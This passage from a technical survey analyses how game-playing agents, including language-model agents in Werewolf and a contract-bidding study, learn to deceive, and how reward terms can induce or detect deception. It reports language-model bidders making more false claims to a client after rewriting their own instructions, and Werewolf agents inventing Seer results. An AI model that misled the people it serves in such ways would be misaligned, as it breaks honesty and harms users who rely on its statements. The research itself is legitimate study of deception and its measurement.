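This probability is zero if Spies always sabotage, 28% if they do so half the time, and still 40% if they never do. So letting a mission succeed earns a Spy trust only if other players expect Spies to sabotage. More generally, if a Spy acts exactly like a Resistance member, its term π_i is the same under either role, so its actions give the observer no evidence.

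Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets, too many for CFR to cover directly. DeepRole searches only as far as later proposals and uses neural networks to estimate what happens after them. Each network receives the current proposer and the 60 probabilities, and outputs w(ρ), the probability that the Resistance wins under each deal. The value for player i is then

V_i = Σ_ρ b(ρ) × u_i(ρ) × [2w(ρ) − 1]

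where u_i(ρ) is what player i gets if the Resistance wins, and the sum runs over the deals that player i cannot tell apart. An Assassin, for example, has three such deals, one for each player who could be Merlin.

DeepRole splits a value by possible deal of the roles instead of by type of reward, so it does not separate what an agent wins by misleading others from what it wins in other ways. Unlike DeepNash, though, it combines these values with beliefs about the roles, so someone who knows the real roles can check whether a Spy's move lowered the probability of the true pair of Spies. A drop would show that the move misled DeepRole's model of an observer, but not that it misled the human players or that the Spy chose it for that reason.

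Serrino and colleagues used DeepRole's beliefs to see how well it identifies Spies. Playing as a Resistance member with four humans, it quickly identified both Spies in games where three missions succeeded, but often failed to do so in games where three missions failed.

### DeepRole's games with people

DeepRole trained entirely through self-play. CFR has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium with more than two players, so the evidence for its strength has to come from actual games. On the website ProAvalon.com, it played 2,189 games with people, who knew which players were programs. It neither wrote nor read chat messages, so it could mislead people only through votes, proposals and missions. Serrino and colleagues compared how often a fifth player won when that player was DeepRole and when it was a human:

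| Fifth player's side | DeepRole, with 4 humans | Human, with 4 humans | DeepRole, with 4 DeepRoles | Human, with 4 DeepRoles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 51.4% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Spy | 67.4% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 60.0% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 38.8% |

The first column covers only 80 games, and its overall figure slightly overstates DeepRole's performance. DeepRole was a Spy in 43 of those games (54%), while the humans in the second column were Spies 40% of the time, and Spies win more often. With the same mix of roles as the humans, DeepRole would have won about 58% of its games, with a standard error of nearly 6 points. The comparison among four DeepRole agents is more reliable because it includes 1,451 games with a human.

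In one game he recorded with commentary, a human player grew exasperated with a teammate that kept rejecting missions the human knew contained no Spies. When the game ended, the teammate turned out to be Merlin. Serrino and colleagues interpret the rejections as a deliberate show of ignorance, which would protect Merlin from the Assassin. If so, concealment was not limited to the Spies, because an agent on the other side had learned to mislead its own allies.

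### Hidden Agenda

Avalon players act through a short list of formal moves. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) trained agents in a game closer to Among Us, where behaviour on a map can also reveal a player's role. Four Crewmates carry fuel cells to a central room while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Periodically, or when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees it fired, all active players move to a voting room. They can't talk, but they can change their public votes over 25 time steps, and each sees the others' votes from the previous step.

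The rewards have several named components:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning or losing | +4 or −4 for each team member |
| Picking up fuel | +0.25 for the Crewmate |
| Depositing fuel | +0.25 for the Crewmate |
| Freezing a Crewmate | +1 for the Impostor, −1 for the Crewmate |

The Impostor receives none of these rewards for being trusted, so trust helps it only by letting it freeze more Crewmates and win. Kopparapu and colleagues used the smaller rewards to encourage agents to engage with the game, and did not estimate a separate value for each.

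The same five agents trained together in every game, with one of them always the Impostor. To help the agents learn, Kopparapu and colleagues gave the network that estimated values everyone's true role during training, and also had each agent practise predicting the others' roles from what it had observed. Neither aid supplied hidden information during actual play.

Ten training runs of a billion steps each ended in three different ways. The Impostor usually won by freezing Crewmates in five runs, the Crewmates usually won by voting in three, and the Crewmates won mainly by delivering fuel in two. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, meaning patterns in which learning settled rather than equilibria in the game-theoretic sense. Learning settled because the winning team won so efficiently that the other team got too little signal to learn a counter-strategy. In the runs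 that Crewmates came to dominate, their predictions of others' roles improved early. Without the two aids, all ten runs ended with the Impostor winning by freezing.

In runs where Crewmates won by delivering fuel, they tended to work in pairs, and Crewmates in the same pair tended to vote the same way. The evidence comes from ten simulated games. The analysis sorted players so that the two closest Crewmates came first, which would make one pair look close even if the agents moved independently, so the second pair and the matching votes are better evidence of pairing. Kopparapu and colleagues also list camping and chasing among the learned behaviours and refer readers to videos, but do not measure either.

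One game shows how votes can influence other players without any words. The Impostor tried to freeze the pink Crewmate and missed. The other players couldn't be sure which of the two had fired, and the group voted out pink. The Impostor then missed the green Crewmate in the same way. Green voted for the Impostor almost continuously, while the Impostor voted first for green and later for blue, another innocent player. Purple eventually sided with green, and the Crewmates won. The Impostor's votes served the same purpose as Red's alibi, although the researchers' explanation of each player's votes is an after-the-fact interpretation.

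### Leagues and cyclic games

Each Impostor in Hidden Agenda learned against the same four Crewmates. An Impostor that won by freezing Crewmates had little experience of a crew that votes well, and Kopparapu and colleagues did not test it against crews from other runs. Limited experience of other opponents is a general weakness of training against a fixed set of partners, even when those partners are learning too.

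Self-play has a related weakness in cyclic games, where no single policy beats all the others. The bettor and caller in the one-bet poker game went through such a cycle. An agent that trains only against its latest opponent can keep cycling indefinitely, forgetting at each step how to play against the opponent it met a few steps earlier.

DeepMind addressed this problem with league training in AlphaStar, its agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The league regularly saves frozen copies of its agents and keeps them as opponents, so an agent that has forgotten how to beat an abandoned strategy can still lose to it.

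The main agents are the ones the designers ultimately want. They play against each other and against the frozen copies, and they more often face the copies they struggle to beat. In one version, the probability of facing a copy is proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the main agent's win rate against it. A main agent therefore faces a copy it beats 50% of the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

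The league also trains exploiters to expose weaknesses in other agents. Main exploiters target the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. An exploiter does not need to be a good all-round player. If it finds one trick that works, the league saves a copy of the exploiter, and the main agents have to learn to counter the trick. The designers periodically reset exploiters to an earlier starting point so that they look for new tricks. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, with all three playable races.

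### Werewolf with language models

In Werewolf, players deceive mostly through what they say. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. Each night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day, the survivors speak in turn and vote someone out.

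Language models can hold the discussions in such a game, but their choices of action are biased. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times, it correctly reasoned each time that it should choose at random, but it played rock too often. In their Werewolf agent, a language model rates how reliable the other players are and proposes three candidate actions. To reduce such biases, a smaller network trained with reinforcement learning then chooses among them. In one discussion, for example, the candidates for a Werewolf were to claim to be the Seer and accuse the likely real one, to cast suspicion on two other players, or to say as little as possible.

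The main reward is 100 points for winning and −100 for losing. One of the smaller rewards closely resembles the votes component in Red's table. The Werewolves gain a point whenever a player votes for someone who is not a Werewolf and lose a point whenever a player votes for one who is, so they are rewarded directly for other players' mistakes. Because the agent learns a single combined value, an observer can't tell how much of a lie's estimated value came from the vote reward.

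During training, four of the seven players in each game used the current policy. The other three came from a population of past copies and six language-model players with set styles, such as a quiet Werewolf that follows the majority and an aggressive one that accuses others. This setup resembles a league without exploiters. The population helped only a little, if at all. Against the finished agent, a copy of it won 30% of games on the villagers' side and 70% as a Werewolf, while a version trained only through self-play won 26% and 66%. These 4-point differences are about as large as the reported margins of error, which are 2 to 4 points.

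Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people. In games with six human players, the seventh won about equally often whether it was the agent or another human:

| Seventh player | On the villagers' side | As a Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% |
| Human | 38% | 66% |

The paper describes bluffs but doesn't report how often they occurred. In one, a Werewolf agent spoke last before a vote, when nobody had yet claimed to be the Seer. It claimed the role and said it had found that player 4, who was innocent, was a Werewolf. Werewolf agents also made mistakes. They sometimes revealed their role, or claimed to be the Doctor one day and said the next that they had no information from the night. Xu and colleagues say these errors became less common when the agent had several candidate actions and a trained policy to choose among them.

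The 2024 agent could choose only among statements that an unchanged language model proposed. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, also changed the language model. The model first plays many games, and a program groups its statements by meaning, so that each group stands for one strategy. The researchers then use CFR to learn which strategies to use in a simplified game where players pick a group instead of a sentence. Finally, they fine-tune the language model to make it more likely to produce statements from the better groups, and repeat the process with the wider range of statements that the new model produces.

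(The paper says that statements with lower regret are preferred. Under its own formula, an action with high regret is one that would have done better than the current policy, so this is probably a slip in the wording.)

Over three iterations, the agent's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% as the Werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the villagers. The 2024 agent's corresponding rates were 69% and 25%, but the margins of error are around 10 points, so the test does not clearly show which method is better.

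The groups of statements also changed. In the first iteration, Werewolves mostly hid their role or posed as villagers, and one group consisted of accidental confessions. That group later disappeared, and new ones appeared in which Werewolves invented results for a Seer's investigation or defended each other by steering suspicion elsewhere. Players on the villagers' side also got better at identifying the Werewolves when asked, from 59% correct in the first iteration to 72% in the third. Xu and colleagues don't report what share of statements fell into each group, which would have given a rough deception rate.

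### Tactics that carry an honesty label

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, came closer to making honesty measurable. They studied One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a shorter game in which some players can swap roles during the night, so a player may not know its own final role. Before speaking, their agent picks one of six tactics. It can offer evidence, accuse someone or defend someone, each either honestly or deceptively. "Honest" means consistent with what the speaker knows or believes. A policy trained on logs of GPT-4's games chooses the tactic, and a language model writes the speech.

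They also analysed a game with two Werewolves and a Robber, who may swap roles with one of them during the night. If α is the probability that the Werewolves assign to the Robber having swapped with nobody, then in the equilibria they found, the Robber's expected payoff is

1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

on a scale where winning is 1 and losing is −1. These equilibria exist only when α is between 1/4 and 1/2. The payoff is 0.25 when α is 1/3 and reaches its maximum of 1 when α is 1/2. What the Robber actually did does not appear in the formula. It profits from the Werewolves holding a particular belief, whether or not that belief is accurate. However, without any discussion the Robber can also guarantee itself a payoff of 1, so in this small game the most that skilful talk can do is avoid a loss.

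In a five-player game against agents based on Google's Gemini, the agent with the trained tactic policy won 70% of the time. It won 62% when a language model chose the tactic, 37% when the choice was random and 40% with no tactics at all. Against agents based on GPT-4, the trained policy won 50% and the alternatives 32% to 37%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so differences of under 10 points mean little. The random result suggests that tactics help only if the agent chooses well among them. These win rates cover all six tactics together, so we can't tell from them whether the honest or the deceptive ones were responsible. The labels also describe what the language model was told to do, and what it said may not have followed the instruction.

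### Whether varied opponents make agents honest

It is tempting to think that a league would make agents honest. Exploiters look for weaknesses, a lie is a weakness if someone can spot it, and an agent that keeps getting caught should learn to stop lying. The one-bet game shows where this reasoning goes wrong. An exploiter can fold to every bet or call every bet, and it will learn whichever leaves the bettor with fewer chips:

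| Share of weak hands that bluff | Bettor's chips per hand if the exploiter folds | If it calls | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 2/3 | 5/3 | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The exploiter hurts a bettor that never bluffs exactly as much as one that always bluffs. It pushes a bettor that bluffs too rarely or too often towards the equilibrium rate of one bluff for every three weak hands.

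Suppose the bettor's bluffs have a tell, some detail that gives them away. The exploiter learns to call the bluffs and fold to the strong hands. If the bettor bluffs with a share b of its weak hands, it averages 1 − b/2 chips a hand. It could stop bluffing and earn 1 chip a hand, or remove the tell, bluff at the equilibrium rate and earn 4/3. A reward in chips therefore favours removing the tell. The exploiter stops the bettor from bluffing only if the bettor cannot remove the tell.

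The Werewolf results fit this account. Training removed the agents' clumsy accidental confessions, and they began to invent Seer results. Neither experiment used exploiters or counted lies, so the evidence is only suggestive.

There is a better argument for honesty, which depends on opponents doing more than calling a bluff. They might also refuse to cooperate with a liar afterwards. Say that a lie gains g points now, and that a player whose partners distrust it loses cooperation worth c points in every later round. If partners catch a lie with probability p and wrongly distrust an honest player with probability f, honesty pays when

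(p − f) × γc/(1 − γ) > g

With c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 points. A lie that gains 3 points then loses more than it gains, on average, if partners catch it more than a third of the time and never make false accusations. If they catch 60% of lies but also distrust 30% of honest players, lying reduces the expected value of future cooperation by only 2.7 points, which is less than the 3 points gained. So to discourage lying, partners need to be good at telling liars from honest players, not just suspicious.

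Hidden-role games mostly fail to meet these conditions. A Werewolf loses the villagers' cooperation whether they catch it lying or it admits its role. Villagers, however, gain by pooling what they know. In a further test by Xu and colleagues, letting the trained policy choose what to say raised the Werewolves' win rate by 4 points and the villagers' by 2. The researchers suggest that Werewolves gained more because they have to make up convincing stories, while villagers can simply be honest. That is plausible, but both gains are within the margins of error. Shared interests also do not always favour openness, as with Merlin's apparent show of ignorance in Avalon.

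An ordinary league does not meet the conditions either, because each match starts afresh and a frozen copy keeps no record of who lied to it in earlier matches. A league could favour honesty if its matches were long, repeated interactions in which players could recognise each other and withdraw cooperation, as some Diplomacy agents do to punish broken promises. The incentive to be honest would then come from the repeated interaction, and the variety of opponents would mainly make it harder to find one deceptive strategy that works on all of them.

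### Bidding agents that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation under competition without reinforcement learning or a league. Two language-model bidders compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of what it can really deliver, and neither fits the client's needs perfectly. A junior web developer, for example, is cheap enough but too slow. The client sees only what the bidders say, while a separate auditing model compares their statements with the profiles. After a session of bidding, the agent reflects on the session and rewrites its own instructions once.

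Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the share of an agent's turns that contained a falsehood rose in all six models:

| Model | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 44% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40% | 60% |
| Grok 4 | 36% | 48% |

Their win rates also rose, for instance from 6% to 48% for GPT-5. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because, in the single-round results used as the baseline, no bidder in either position won more than 12% of the time, even though the client was instructed to name a winner.

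Ying and colleagues also gave some agents guidance to stay honest, warning them that getting caught would ruin their reputation. Those agents made false claims in fewer turns, about 40% of them. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that honest persuasion takes more rhetorical effort. However, they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, so by that definition the two models told more lies under the honesty guidance.

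*Evolving Deception* calls deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy", which would mean that a population of deceivers could resist newcomers with other strategies. The experiment did not test this. Only one bidder rewrote its instructions, and only once, while its rival and the client stayed fixed. The client could not check the bidders' claims and never learned to discount them. It was like the frozen caller facing the bettor, except that the client was too trusting. The study is good evidence that language models quickly find and exploit such trust. It does not show what would happen if clients learned which bidders had misled them and stopped hiring them.

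No league-training study appears to have measured honesty as an outcome. A direct test would train one copy of an agent through self-play and another in a league, let new opponents adapt to each, and count lies in games where the logs record what every speaker knew. It would have to count lies that opponents believed separately from lies they caught. Otherwise, a league that had only removed the lies that were easy to catch would appear to have made its agents more honest.

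## Rescue the General: a separate reward for misleading others

Counting the lies that opponents believed requires a way to measure belief. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) measures belief in Rescue the General, a game without speech, and gives an agent a separate reward for making other players less sure of its true role. The poker, Stratego and Avalon agents were rewarded for misleading others only through their ordinary winnings.

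Rescue the General is a game with three teams. Blue players try to rescue a general, red players try to kill the general first, and green players are neutral. Roles are hidden, players see only the part of the map around them, and nobody can talk. The main scenario has four blue players, one red and one green, so a blue player has to cooperate with others before it knows who is on its side.

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) later trained agents on the same game in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*. Their version uses a 32 × 32 grid, where players can move, shoot in a chosen direction, act on something nearby (such as the general), or call a vote near a dead body. Red can therefore give itself away only through its actions, such as where it walks and whom it shoots.

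### How Bayesian belief manipulation works

Suppose an observer gives a player probability b(z) of having role z, and expects a player with that role to take action a with probability π_z(a). When the observer sees the action, Bayes' rule changes its belief in the player's true role, z*, to

b′(z*) = b(z*) × π_z*(a) / Σ_z b(z)π_z(a)

The new belief is the old one multiplied by a factor, which Aitchison and colleagues call ρ:

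ρ = π_z*(a) / Σ_z b(z)π_z(a)

ρ is above 1 if the action made the true role look more likely and below 1 if it made the role look less likely. Bayesian belief manipulation gives the agent an intrinsic reward of −log ρ, using the natural logarithm, so the agent is rewarded for lowering the observer's belief in its true role and penalized for raising it.

DeepRole used the same rule in Avalon to infer other players' roles. Here the agent applies it to itself from an observer's point of view, so it has to estimate both what the observer currently believes about its role and what the observer thinks the agent can see. Walking straight towards the general, for instance, is informative only if the observer thinks the agent knows where the general is.

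For example, an observer watching a red player might believe that the player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. A blue player would get these numbers just by counting the other five players.

| Probability of the action under red, green, blue | ρ | Belief in red afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 | −1.10 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.69 |
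| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +1.39 |

In the first row, the denominator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ is 0.6/0.2 = 3. This action is typical of red players and triples the observer's belief in red. The second action is typical of green players and halves that belief. The third is typical of blue players and earns the largest reward, because the observer already thought blue was the most likely role.

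The designer multiplies the bonus by a weight and adds it to the reward from the game. The agent keeps separate value estimates for future game score and future bonuses. This is a reward decomposition like the component Q-values of Red's alibi, but one component concerns what someone else believes.

Each bonus is the logarithm of a ratio of beliefs, so without discounting, the intermediate beliefs cancel and the bonuses over a game sum to log(b_start/b_end), where b_start and b_end are the observer's belief in red's true role at the start and end of the game. If the belief starts at 0.2, triples after red's first action and later returns to 0.2, the total is zero. With discounting, early bonuses count for more than late ones, so red benefits from delaying discovery, even if the observer is certain to find out in the end.

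### Observers who know the trick

The second action in the table earns a bonus because red players rarely take it. Suppose red players learn this and start taking it as often as green players do. Once the observer accounts for this change, the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so ρ is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The action used to halve the observer's belief that the player is red, but now it doubles that belief, so the bonus of 0.69 becomes a penalty of 0.69.

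This holds more generally. Averaged over everything that red might do, the bonus is

−Σ_a π_z*(a) log[π_z*(a)/π̄(a)]

where π̄(a) = Σ_z b(z)π_z(a) is how often the observer expects the action from a player of unknown role. The sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative. So an observer that has the right idea of red's policy, and of what red can see, never pays red a positive bonus on average. The best that red can do is to act exactly like a player of unknown role and earn zero.

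To do better than that, red needs observers to be wrong about how it plays or what it knows. Bluffs in poker were also most profitable against a caller that had not yet adjusted to them.

### What the bonus did to red and blue

Aitchison and colleagues did two groups of four training runs, each run with 300 million interactions. Red's bonus had a weight of 0.5 in one group and 0 in the other.

| | Bonus weight 0.5 | Bonus weight 0 |
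|---|---|---|
| Blue's average probability on true roles | 0.617 | 0.707 |
| Red's game score | −7.21 | −8.71 |

When red received a bonus for deceiving, blue was worse at identifying roles and red scored 1.5 points more than without the bonus. The scores exclude the bonus itself, so red did better at the game, although both scores were well below zero.

Each group had only four runs, and the uncertainty intervals for the two role-prediction figures overlap, so the evidence that the bonus misled blue is suggestive at best.

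Aitchison and colleagues compare both figures with 0.659, which they give as the result of counting players alone. By that baseline, deceptive red left blue worse informed than if blue had watched nothing. But they do not derive the baseline, and it is hard to reconstruct. A blue player that gives each of the other five players probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 puts an average of 0.44 on their true roles, or 0.53 if it includes its own role, which it knows. Neither average matches 0.659, so the baseline was not calculated this way. The comparison between the two groups does not depend on the baseline.

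Surprisingly, red did not learn to deceive when the bonus was off, although a red player has an obvious reason to hide. It was also surprising that the neutral green player learned to deceive without being rewarded for it.

For red, the most likely explanation is a weak learning signal. Hiding improves red's score only if red then uses the extra time well, and an agent that usually loses sees few examples of that. When Sane and colleagues trained red on the game's reward alone, it won about 10% of the time. The losing teams in Hidden Agenda had the same difficulty. The bonus avoids this problem by rewarding red immediately for every misleading action, whether or not red goes on to win.

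Green's case is harder to explain. Perhaps green gained more from being taken for blue, or its own task made its identity less obvious. Green may also have had no strategy of hiding, and its ordinary play may just have looked like somebody else's. The experiment didn't distinguish between these explanations.

### A later test with the opposite result

Sane and colleagues compared the bonus with training on game reward alone, and with a method of their own called D-BOS. The table shows how often the deceiving side won, with standard errors:

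| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10.1% ± 4.2 | 34.3% ± 3.2 |
| With deception bonus | 4.7% ± 1.1 | 24.3% ± 9.8 |
| D-BOS, three steps ahead | 20.5% ± 13.8 | 42.3% ± 8.8 |
| D-BOS, one step ahead, with separate observers | not reported | 55.7% ± 4.8 |

Agents with the bonus won less often than agents without it in both games, and they scored slightly lower in a third game, in which players collect coins. Sane and colleagues conclude that fixed deception goals are brittle, but their results support this only weakly. The gap is about 1.2 standard errors in Rescue the General and about one in Avalon, so either could be due to chance, although the fact that agents with the bonus did worse in all three games is some evidence of a real effect.

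The result conflicts with the higher score that Aitchison and colleagues reported. One study measured score and the other win rate, and they trained their agents differently, so both could be right. But the conflict is a reason not to assume that a deception bonus reliably helps the deceiver.

Sane and colleagues suggest that an agent with the bonus becomes so cautious that observers find its caution suspicious. They may be right, but the win rates could also be explained by a red player having less time to hunt for the general because it spends time trying to look innocent.

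They also call the bonus myopic because it is calculated from a single step at a time. This criticism seems less fair, since the agent learns to maximise the sum of the bonuses, which depends on where the observer's belief ends up. Their better objection is that the bonus always rewards an agent for hiding its role, even from an ally who would help if it knew, and even when hiding is no longer useful.

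D-BOS does not fix the direction in which the agent shifts observers' beliefs. It trains a value function to predict future game reward from the agent's own observation and the observers' estimated beliefs. It then calculates how the agent's actions over the next few steps would change those beliefs, and adjusts the policy towards beliefs with a higher predicted reward. This pushes the agent towards openness if it wins more when others know its role, and towards concealment if it wins more when they are wrong.

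The version that separately estimates what each observer thinks the agent can see showed the clearest gain, in Avalon. Its win rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of the agent trained on game reward alone, a gap of more than three standard errors. Looking further ahead did not always help, because errors in the estimated beliefs accumulate. In Rescue the General, the win rate fell to 6.6% when D-BOS looked five steps ahead. All of these agents played opponents that had trained alongside them, and Sane and colleagues leave open how they would perform against opponents they had not trained with.

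### Logging the bonus without paying it

A researcher can calculate the bonus, −log ρ, even for agents that never receive it, and Aitchison and colleagues logged its raw value for all players, including those not trained on it. A designer who measured only red, the most obvious candidate for deception, would have had no reason to look for it in green.

Used this way, the bonus detects deception. A run of positive values marks a stretch of play in which an observer was losing track of the agent's true role, and the largest value marks the action that misled the observer most. The bonus works on movement as well as votes, and it does not depend on the agent's own account of its motives.

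But it measures an effect, and deception also requires intention. Intention is easy to argue for in an agent trained with the bonus, since misleading others is part of what it learned to maximise, but not in green. Retraining green among blue players that cannot respond to its role would be one way to test for it. If green then stopped looking like blue, its earlier play probably depended on being misjudged. If nothing changed, the resemblance was probably an accident.

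The separate value estimate predicts future deception bonuses but leaves out the game points that deception earns. When blue mistakes red for a teammate and red then kills the general, the points for that go into the estimate for the game score, just as the chips from a successful bluff went into the ordinary total. An agent can therefore earn much of its score through deception even when the bonus weight is zero and deception itself is not rewarded.

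The value function in D-BOS comes closer to filling this gap, because it takes the observers' beliefs as an input. Sane and colleagues suggest inspecting it to see what an agent is trying to make others believe. A researcher could use it to predict the reward first with the observers' current beliefs and then with every observer certain of the true role, and subtract the second prediction from the first. This counterfactual value difference would estimate what the agent gains from being misjudged.

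The estimate could still be misleading because the value function learns from games that actually happened. Early in a game, red is usually well hidden and has lost nothing yet, so the function may attribute rewards to the false belief when they really come from having plenty of time left.

### Reversing the sign

If the agent receives +log ρ instead, it earns a bonus for making its true role clearer. In the example, the action typical of red would add 1.10 to the agent's reward, and the one typical of green would subtract 0.69. Aitchison and colleagues proposed an honesty bonus of this kind but did not test it.

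A weight large enough to teach deception may be too small to teach openness. A deceptive agent's total bonus has no upper limit as the observer's belief approaches zero, but an open agent can only raise that belief to 1. Starting from a belief of 0.2, the most an open agent can earn from one observer over a game, without discounting, is log 5, or 1.61. At a weight of 0.5, that is 0.80 points, compared with the 1.5 points that separated deceptive red from ordinary red.

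The nearest experiment is older. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals carries the reward. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice maximises

E[r] + βI, with I = E[KL(π_g ‖ π₀)]

π_g is her policy when the goal is g, and π₀ is her average policy over both goals. The divergence is large when her actions depend heavily on the goal, which makes the goal easy to guess. A positive β rewards her for this dependence, and a negative β penalizes her for it.

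With a negative β, this is very close to Bayesian belief manipulation. The average bonus for red worked out above was also the negative of the divergence between an agent's policy and a mixture of policies. But Strouse and colleagues weight the mixture by how common each goal is, not by what Bob currently believes. Alice therefore needs no model of Bob, and she trained without interacting with him.

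The first test used a 5 × 5 grid with the two goals in the top corners. The reward was 1 for reaching the correct goal and −1 for reaching the wrong one. With β at 0.025, Alice moved sideways towards her goal from the first step. With β at −0.025, she went up as far as she could before turning, which hid the goal for as long as possible without lengthening her route. Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice and trained Bob. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when she was hiding it than when she was sharing it. With an Alice trained without the extra term, his time fell in between, closer to his time with the sharing version.

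Alice could hide her goal in that grid at no disadvantage, but in a second game hiding it meant taking a longer route. She needed a key to open a door and could take either the key for her door, which revealed the goal, or a master key that was further away. Without the extra term, or with β at 0.25, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every game. With β at −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, which differed in their random initialisation. Bobs trained against these Alices beat or tied with them much less than half the time.

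These results show that changing one sign can turn a policy that hides its goal into one that shares it. They are weaker evidence about honesty under competition, because Alice trained without Bob and so could not learn how much revealing her goal would hurt her performance.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the honesty bonus itself. Their agents estimate what others believe about their goals, and earn a reward when an action moves that belief towards the truth:

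r′ = r + β(D_before − D_after)

D is the divergence between the estimated belief and the true goal. With the two distributions in the order Liu and colleagues use, D is infinite whenever the observer gives any probability to a wrong goal, so it presumably needs some adjustment in practice. If the distributions are swapped, D becomes −log b(g), where b(g) is the belief in the true goal, and the extra reward is exactly β log ρ, which is Bayesian belief manipulation with its sign reversed.

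Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a leader who knows which exit to use and a follower who has to guess. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two exits apart for five steps, and the pair need 18 moves in total. A longer route that makes the leader's exit obvious earlier reduces the total to 16. In their experiments, they report better results and shorter training than several standard methods.

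They also argue that an agent cannot gain reward by going in a loop if the observer's belief ends where it began, but this is wrong when rewards are discounted. If an agent gains, say, 1 point by making its goal clearer now and loses 1 point, discounted to 0.9, by obscuring it again on the next step, its net gain is 0.1. An honesty bonus in Rescue the General would have the same loophole, so a red player could gain a little reward by alternately revealing and hiding its role.

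Liu and colleagues tested only cooperative tasks, in which leader and follower both gain from openness. Making its intentions clear can hurt an agent's performance even without an opponent. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent had to show its intention as it crossed tunnels with coloured obstacles, and it performed worse as the weight on clarity rose. Clarity would hurt red more, because blue could use what it learned to stop red from reaching the general. No published experiment appears to have trained a red player, or any hidden-role player in a similar position, with the sign of the clarity reward reversed.

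### Hiding a role and saying something false

Bayesian belief manipulation requires the other agents' beliefs during training. These are easy to get when the designer runs every player, but much harder when some players are people, because the designer has to ask for their beliefs or guess them. Any error in those beliefs makes ρ inaccurate, so an agent could earn a bonus for misleading a player who actually knew its role.

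Even with perfect beliefs, ρ depends only on the probability of the true role, not on how the remaining probability is divided between the other roles. The action typical of green left the observer with beliefs of 0.1 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.3 for blue. An action that red, green and blue take with probabilities of 0.1, 0.225 and 0.225 also has a ρ of 0.5, but it leaves beliefs of 0.1, 0.225 and 0.675. Both actions earn a reward of 0.69, although the first makes the observer think that the red player is probably green, while the second only makes red less likely and leaves the other two roles in the same proportion as before.

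The survey *AI Deception* (2025) treats hiding an aim and conveying a false one as different kinds of deception. In the first, called dissimulation, an agent keeps its behaviour consistent with several possible aims so that an observer stays unsure. The second is more active and convinces the observer of a false aim. This often reduces the agent's reward in the short run but has a stronger and more lasting effect. Strouse and colleagues' method can produce only dissimulation, since it can at most reduce the information Alice gives Bob to zero. The bonus in Rescue the General rewards both kinds without distinguishing between them.

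The mismatch between ρ and lying is clearer when agents speak. As the Impostor in the Among Us round, Red could mislead the others with a true remark about Storage. If they became less suspicious, ρ for Red's true role would be below 1, and a detector based on ρ would flag a true statement. Red could instead be a Crewmate who panics and falsely claims to have been with Green all along. If the others believe this, they become more confident that Red is a Crewmate, which is correct, so ρ is above 1. The same detector would classify the lie as openness, and an honesty bonus would reward it.

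Catching that lie would require tracking the observer's belief about where Red was, instead of which team Red is on. The formula would still work with locations in place of roles, but the designer would have to choose in advance which facts to include and track a belief about each one. Rescue the General has no speech and only three roles, so one belief was enough.

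## Diplomacy messages: detecting false proposals from value estimates

Players in the board game Diplomacy talk all the time, unlike players in Rescue the General. They can lie about almost anything, but much of what they say is about the orders they will give next. Those orders become public at the end of the turn, so anyone can compare them with what a player promised.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 territories called supply centres. Whoever holds 18 of them wins. Each turn, players exchange private messages in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring territory or support another unit, including another player's. The game has no dice, and the side with more units wins a disputed territory, so players need each other's support to advance. They make deals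 to get that support, but the rules don't force them to keep their deals.

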